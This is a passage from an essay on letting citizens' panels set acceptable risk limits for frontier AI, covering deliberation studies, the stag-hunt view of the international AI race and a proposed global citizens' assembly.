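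Deliberation can also be fairly quick. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used AI to help more than 1,500 people develop guidelines for chatbots on subjects such as medical advice. The process took two weeks and cost about $10,000, and at least 75 percent of people supported each set of guidelines. Choosing a tolerable chance of a million deaths would deserve more time, but probably not years. The National Academies committee accepted that involving non-experts can cause confusion and delay, but argued that getting a decision right the first time is often cheaper overall.

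The lack of reliable methods for estimating a single model's risk is more likely to cause delays, but any regulator that wanted an estimate before release would have that problem, with or without a citizens' panel.

### Other countries

The hardest objection to answer is that an American panel can't bind a Chinese developer, and a strict limit in one country might only help its rivals.

As a partial reply, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which every hunter would rather catch a stag together but will settle for a hare alone if they expect the others to give up. On this view, countries race mainly because they don't trust each other to slow down, so they need assurance more than force. Evaluators who judge a company by its own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore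 propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and governments.

Their argument depends on governments preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If one government thinks it could gain a permanent advantage by racing, assurance that the others will slow down would only make racing more tempting. An assembly also has no power to enforce a limit, and governments may not agree on where to discuss one. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the United Nations will hold the second session of its AI forum in May 2027, while China wants to build an alternative structure.

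Consulting people across borders is at least practical. The Collective Intelligence Project held a structured online dialogue with 1,103 people in 69 countries, though it warns that the results don't represent each country's population. A larger version with random selection could show governments whether people in rival countries would tolerate similar levels of risk. In the meantime, a country can apply its panel's limit to every model that companies train or sell there, including foreign ones. Access to a large market would give foreign developers a reason to comply, but the limit wouldn't protect anyone from models they built and used only in their own countries.
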